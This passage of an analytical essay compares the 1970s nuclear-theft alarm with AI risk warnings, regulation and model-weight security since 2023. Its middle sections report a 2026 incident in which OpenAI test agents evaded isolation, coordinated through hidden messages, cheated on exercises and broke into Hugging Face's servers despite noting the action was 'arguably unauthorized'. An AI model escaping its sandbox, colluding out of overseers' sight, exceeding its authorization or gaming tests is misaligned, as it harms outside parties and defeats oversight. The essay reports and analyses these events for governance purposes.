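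Like the student bomb designs, the boat did not demonstrate a catastrophe. The students showed that information was public, and the boat program showed that a learning system can satisfy an instruction in a way its designers did not want. The program's designers noticed the fault immediately and could switch it off, so it gave no evidence about a machine that understood its position and resisted correction. Critics could fairly reply that finding such faults early is how engineers normally learn to fix them, a reply Taylor's opponents could not make about a stolen bomb.

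The people who warned about AI therefore needed more trust from their audience than Taylor did, but their audience had less reason to give it. Turing and Wiener had great reputations, but not for building intelligent machines. Yudkowsky had no formal credentials, and Bostrom was a philosopher. Audiences had more reason to trust the warnings when someone like Russell joined in, although even he was judging systems that did not yet exist.

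### Nobody in charge

The AEC was slow, but it could regulate the companies that held plutonium, and its first rules on guarding the material took effect four years after Taylor changed his mind. Wiener had no equivalent agency to turn to. Governments paid for much of the early research on AI, but no agency licensed computer programs or was responsible for considering what they might do.

When officials considered the warnings, they mostly set them aside. In October 2016 a White House report on AI advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy, a view most researchers shared. The report also recommended that officials monitor progress towards human-level AI. That month President Obama joked in *Wired* that someone should stay close to the power cord, though Good had explained in 1970 why cutting the power might not work. AEC officials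 had much less excuse for delay in 1972, because the facilities already held plutonium.

The British government went further in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, saying that it took seriously the long-term risk of AI at odds with human aims. It promised to monitor the risk and prepare for it. Even a fully persuaded minister would have had no regulator with the power to inspect an AI company's work before release.

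## The AI alarm since 2023, compared with the nuclear alarm of 1973 to 1980

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI systems. Earlier warnings had come mostly from people who did not build such systems. Like Taylor, Hinton had helped create what he now feared. His departure opened the public phase of the AI alarm, as the CBS broadcast of August 1973 had opened the nuclear one.

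### Warnings from the people who build it

Hinton had once expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, but he no longer thought it would take that long. Four weeks after his announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument or proposal, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. But it gave legislators no measures to consider, whereas Willrich and Taylor had given Congress a book of proposals.

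AI experts were also more divided than the nuclear experts of the 1970s. Most people who had worked on bombs agreed with Taylor that a small group could make a crude one. Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Bengio signed the statement, but LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Nobody can settle their disagreement from experience, because none of the three has built a machine that surpasses people at everything.

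The nuclear industry had mostly denied that there was a threat, whereas the leaders of the main AI companies signed the warning about their own product. Some officials distrust the companies' motives. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, because large firms can afford compliance costs that small ones cannot. It is relevant to which rules to adopt, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

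By November 2026, Anthropic had mentioned to investors the possibility of powerful systems escaping human control, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this mention does not show how likely Anthropic thinks such an escape is.

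### Promises, a veto and a milder law

In July 2023, less than three months after Hinton's announcement, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. According to the fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki, these were a first step while the government worked on regulation. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later. The nuclear rules on guarding lasted longer because the AEC and then the NRC wrote them as regulations under an Act of Congress.

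California's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor. Opponents, including many researchers and start-up investors, argued that the bill would punish companies for what others did with their openly released models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by size and cost, although a small specialised model might be more dangerous, and he asked a group of experts for advice.

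A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, supports the law's approach of first collecting evidence from companies, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law covers.

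The nearest nuclear equivalent is the AEC's rule of January 1967, which required larger holders to put their accounting procedures in writing. It too left each company to decide how to guard its plant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways around both limits, left messages for one another and divided up the work. METR, one of two outside groups that investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's main servers and copied four private code collections.

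OpenAI had told the agents to solve exercises in breaking into software. It had 898 of these exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents went looking for the answers on other companies' computers. Most already had the required answer by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the test to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

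OpenAI traced the attack partly to the fault its boat-racing program had shown ten years earlier, and used the boat to illustrate its account. The program had pursued points without doing harm outside the game, but the agents damaged another company's security. The intrusion continued even though one agent's recorded reasoning included the words "arguably unauthorized".

The nuclear alarm had no event like this. Neither Munich nor India's test involved a group trying to steal material for a bomb. At Hugging Face, AI systems acted outside their makers' control, a small-scale case of what people had warned of for decades. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

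The event is weaker evidence for a catastrophe. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the tests, and the agents used login details that people had left exposed on the internet. When the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, it began stopping the test runs that day. The event shows that current systems can cause harm nobody asked for, but not that a system would resist being switched off. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

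### Who could check

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July and named outside firms that would help investigate. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings on the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

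This was more openness than the AEC had offered about Apollo, where the main documents took decades to come out. However, OpenAI had invited the investigators, while GAO's auditors worked for Congress. The auditors also needed no special knowledge to check a fence, but outsiders who want to check an AI company's claims need its records, its models and a good deal of computing power.

AI developers have a conflict of interest when they decide whether a model they want to sell has passed their own safety tests. The AEC had one too, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but the developers' conflict is more direct, since the AEC's commissioners did not own the plants. Congress ended the AEC's double role in 1975, about 17 months after the CBS broadcast. AI had no public regulator whose duties could be split in this way.

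The OpenAI case also shows how a company can miss a danger without intending to hide it. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the people handling a related security problem did not know how significant this was. They closed the holes they had found and allowed the tests to resume. The AEC inspectors who passed the plant with the thin steel shed made a similar mistake.

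In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including that the government has no legal right of access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' claims, and no official has the power to stop a dangerous system. The AEC could inspect its licensees and withdraw their licences, but for years it used these powers timidly. Giving an AI regulator the same powers would close the gaps in the rules, but the regulator would still have to use them.

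### Calls to slow down, and the accord

After the attack, some of the strongest demands for restraint came from the industry. One was an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators and coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate with one another. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

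Seventeen days later President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Three of the six companies had recently reported models doing this.

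The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company must find its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common testing method, so auditors could apply quite different standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

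In early December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and that they would aim for a first board review by the January date (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). If they keep to this, the controls will be in place about four months after the signing, whereas the NRC took more than three years to turn its 1976 findings into a final rule. Unlike the NRC's deadlines, though, these are not legally binding, so a company that misses one risks only embarrassment.

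Like the AEC's policy of 1955, the accord relies on the owner's self-interest. An AI company has commercial reasons to prevent scandals and protect its models from rivals. Those reasons may be too weak when most of the damage would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

### One regulator or several

Before 1980 a company that wanted to hold weapon-usable material in the United States needed a licence from a single agency. The NRC could tell 15 sites to improve their defences before it had finished writing a general rule. An AI company in 2026 answers to different authorities in different places, and none of them requires it to have a licence to train a model.

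The European Union has the most extensive rules. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models began a year later. Companies with the most powerful models must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so Hinton and the extinction statement did not prompt it, just as Willrich and Taylor did not prompt the AEC's rules of 1973. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

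The EU has also postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as credit scoring. Less than a week before they were to apply in August 2026, it moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that safety law already covers. TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act* attributes the delay to missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. These rules are not mainly about catastrophes, but the same shortage of inspectors and standards could slow the rules that are.

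AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares three US state laws, all focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Several bills in Congress would require audits and let officials suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026.

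| Step | Date | Time since the alarm became public |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear theft** (from August 1973) | | |
| Searches and alarms at plants, proposed before the alarm | spring 1974 | about 8 months |
| Regulation moves from the AEC to the NRC | January 1975 | 17 months |
| Rule describing the attack a plant must defeat | late 1979 | about 6 years |
| **AI** (from May 2023) | | |
| Voluntary commitments by seven US companies | July 2023 | under 3 months |
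| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 27 months |
| California's law | January 2026 | 32 months |
| New York's law | January 2027 | 44 months |
| Audits in Illinois | 2028 | at least 56 months |

Judging by these dates, governments have written binding rules for AI somewhat faster than the NRC wrote its 1979 rule, but the AI rules require less. A nuclear plant needed an NRC-approved system that could defeat a specified attack. California's law lets a developer decide what counts as adequate protection, as long as it publishes its decision. By 1973 the AEC had also regulated private companies for nearly two decades, whereas the AI legislators began with almost no staff or precedents.

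The delay can also be measured from the first serious failure. The AEC's investigators reported the shortage at Apollo in late 1965, and the first rules on guarding took effect more than four and a half years later, in July 1970. Less than five months passed between the Hugging Face attack and the White House's announcement of dates in December 2026, so it is too early to call the AI response slower.

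The attack appears to have changed some minds. On 18 November 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed outside audits and a shutdown requirement two years earlier, released recommendations for both. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes proposals for the state to set baseline standards, order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI in designing its successors. The governor's office cited the escapes from testing environments as a reason for these measures, which are still proposals.

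Federal policy changed less. In June 2026 Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release, and Crowell & Moring judged in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the accord went in the opposite direction. The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to an unreviewed machine summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The FTC is investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

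### How strong an attacker?

In the 1970s, regulators argued over whether a plant should be able to stop three robbers or fifteen trained men. People who protect AI models now have a similar argument about guarding the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's controls.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, where Jenkins had studied nuclear terrorists. The report considers 38 ways someone might steal weights and sets out five security levels, from protection against opportunistic criminals to protection against the most capable governments. A company can use the levels to state which attackers it is prepared for, much as the NRC's design basis threat defined the attackers that nuclear plants had to be prepared for.

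For the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a non-profit task force, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. That is more than 60 times the size of Rosenbaum's group, but the head counts are not directly comparable, because 1,000 people at keyboards do not have to get past a fence together. The AI estimate has a better basis in experience, since governments do break into foreign computer networks, including those of large technology companies, whereas nobody had ever raided a nuclear plant for bomb material.

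The draft would apply much of the nuclear security of the 1970s to AI. Staff with closer access to the weights would undergo stricter background checks, and no one could enter the most sensitive rooms alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a foreign intelligence service and suggest that companies may need the government's help. Kerr-McGee asked its workers about their affairs, an example of how far an employer may take such checks if nobody limits them.

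No law requires companies to meet the highest level. The task force wants them to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029 and then put it into effect within six months. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public promise (*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)). The nuclear industry was in a similar state before 1970, when guarding was up to each licensee.

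Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, to see what would make companies comply. They compared three approaches: a government agency that could inspect, attempt break-ins and suspend operations; certification by the industry; and self-regulation. They expected the agency to give the most security and impose the highest costs, and said the choice depends on how serious one thinks the danger is. Builder's division at the NRC had become stuck on the same question in 1976.

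### The objections

The main objections to the nuclear alarm concerned terrorists' motives and civil liberties. Skeptics of the AI warnings more often question whether such dangerous AI can be built, and whether the proposed remedies would harm innovation and open research.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made one of the most thorough sceptical cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They argue that doing well on tests does not give a machine power in the world, and that engineers have many ways to limit a system even if its goals are imperfect, such as restricting its access, monitoring it and designing it to fail safely. LeCun argues that current language models lack an understanding of the physical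 world and will not lead to human-level intelligence.

This argument can explain the Hugging Face incident without a new theory of hostile machines. On this view, OpenAI ran a capable program with weak restrictions and poor monitoring, and better engineering would have stopped it, as it would a computer virus. The argument is weak because it assumes that companies will do the engineering in time. OpenAI did not, though it had more knowledge and money than almost anyone and had signs of trouble for weeks. Even if LeCun is right about the route to human-level intelligence, that does not make present systems safe, since the agents needed only to be good at breaking into computers.

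Sceptics also object that strict rules would entrench a few large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that confining powerful models to a handful of firms would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems. They prefer to strengthen defences across society. Open models let universities, small firms and poorer countries examine and adapt the technology, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them. Eisenhower's government could not take back the reactor knowledge it had declassified either, but it could still control the plutonium.

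The security measures would also restrict how researchers can work, an effect that is easy to overlook in a budget. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on moving data might make it impossible to train a model across several distant sites. This is a more serious objection than the nuclear companies' complaints about the price of guards, and it deserves a separate answer.

Warnings about AI still depend on a claim about motive, but they need to show only that a machine may pursue a task in a harmful way, not that it hates people. Jenkins could study hundreds of attacks in which terrorists had chosen not to kill more people. The comparable evidence about AI systems is a few years of tests and incidents, and each new model may behave differently from the last.

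### Scholars on the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most draw on the first years of the bomb, the arms race, international inspection or the regulation of reactors, not on the 1970s dispute over theft from private companies. Their conclusions vary. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that a leading AI company could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work. Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed that AI developers, like reactor operators, should have to show that their systems are safe.

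Critics answer that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to inspect. They add that the world agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, while experts still disagree about the danger of AI. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

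Two of the critics' points lose some force in a comparison with the 1970s. Private companies held the material that Taylor worried about, and no terrorist had ever exploded a nuclear bomb, so the experts of 1974 were also arguing about something that had never happened. Still, officials had a good deal of influence over the licensees, because nearly all of them did or might do government work. By contrast, Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation of more than $1.3 trillion, and the largest AI companies can hire more specialists than most regulators can.

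The difference that Bill Joy pointed out in 2000 remains the hardest to get around. Plutonium is scarce, and stealing 5 kg leaves a plant 5 kg short, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so material accountancy would show nothing missing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which likens the consequences of the two technologies, notes that models spread cheaply once someone has released them.

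One partial substitute is to limit how quickly data can leave. To take an invented example, if a model's weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and the connection physically allowed out only one gigabyte a day, copying them would take nearly three years. The SL5 draft uses this principle, which gives guards time much as a thick vault does. Such a limit does not protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can pass on some of the know-how behind a model in a short conversation.

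The advanced chips needed to train the largest AI models are a kind of scarce material, and several authors Hatz reviewed propose tracking them as governments track uranium. Only a few companies make the chips, and inspectors could count them. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find a hidden store, and once someone has published a trained model, controlling chips can no longer contain it.

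Some AI risk warnings involve no thief, because the danger comes from the model itself. Plutonium cannot act on its own, so the designers of its safeguards have to think only about keeping people away from it. Thiergart and colleagues count a misbehaving model as a kind of insider, but they left measures against it for a later version of their draft. Four months after they published the draft, OpenAI finished rebuilding the system its agents had misused, and according to its own timeline, the agents were back on the internet the same day.
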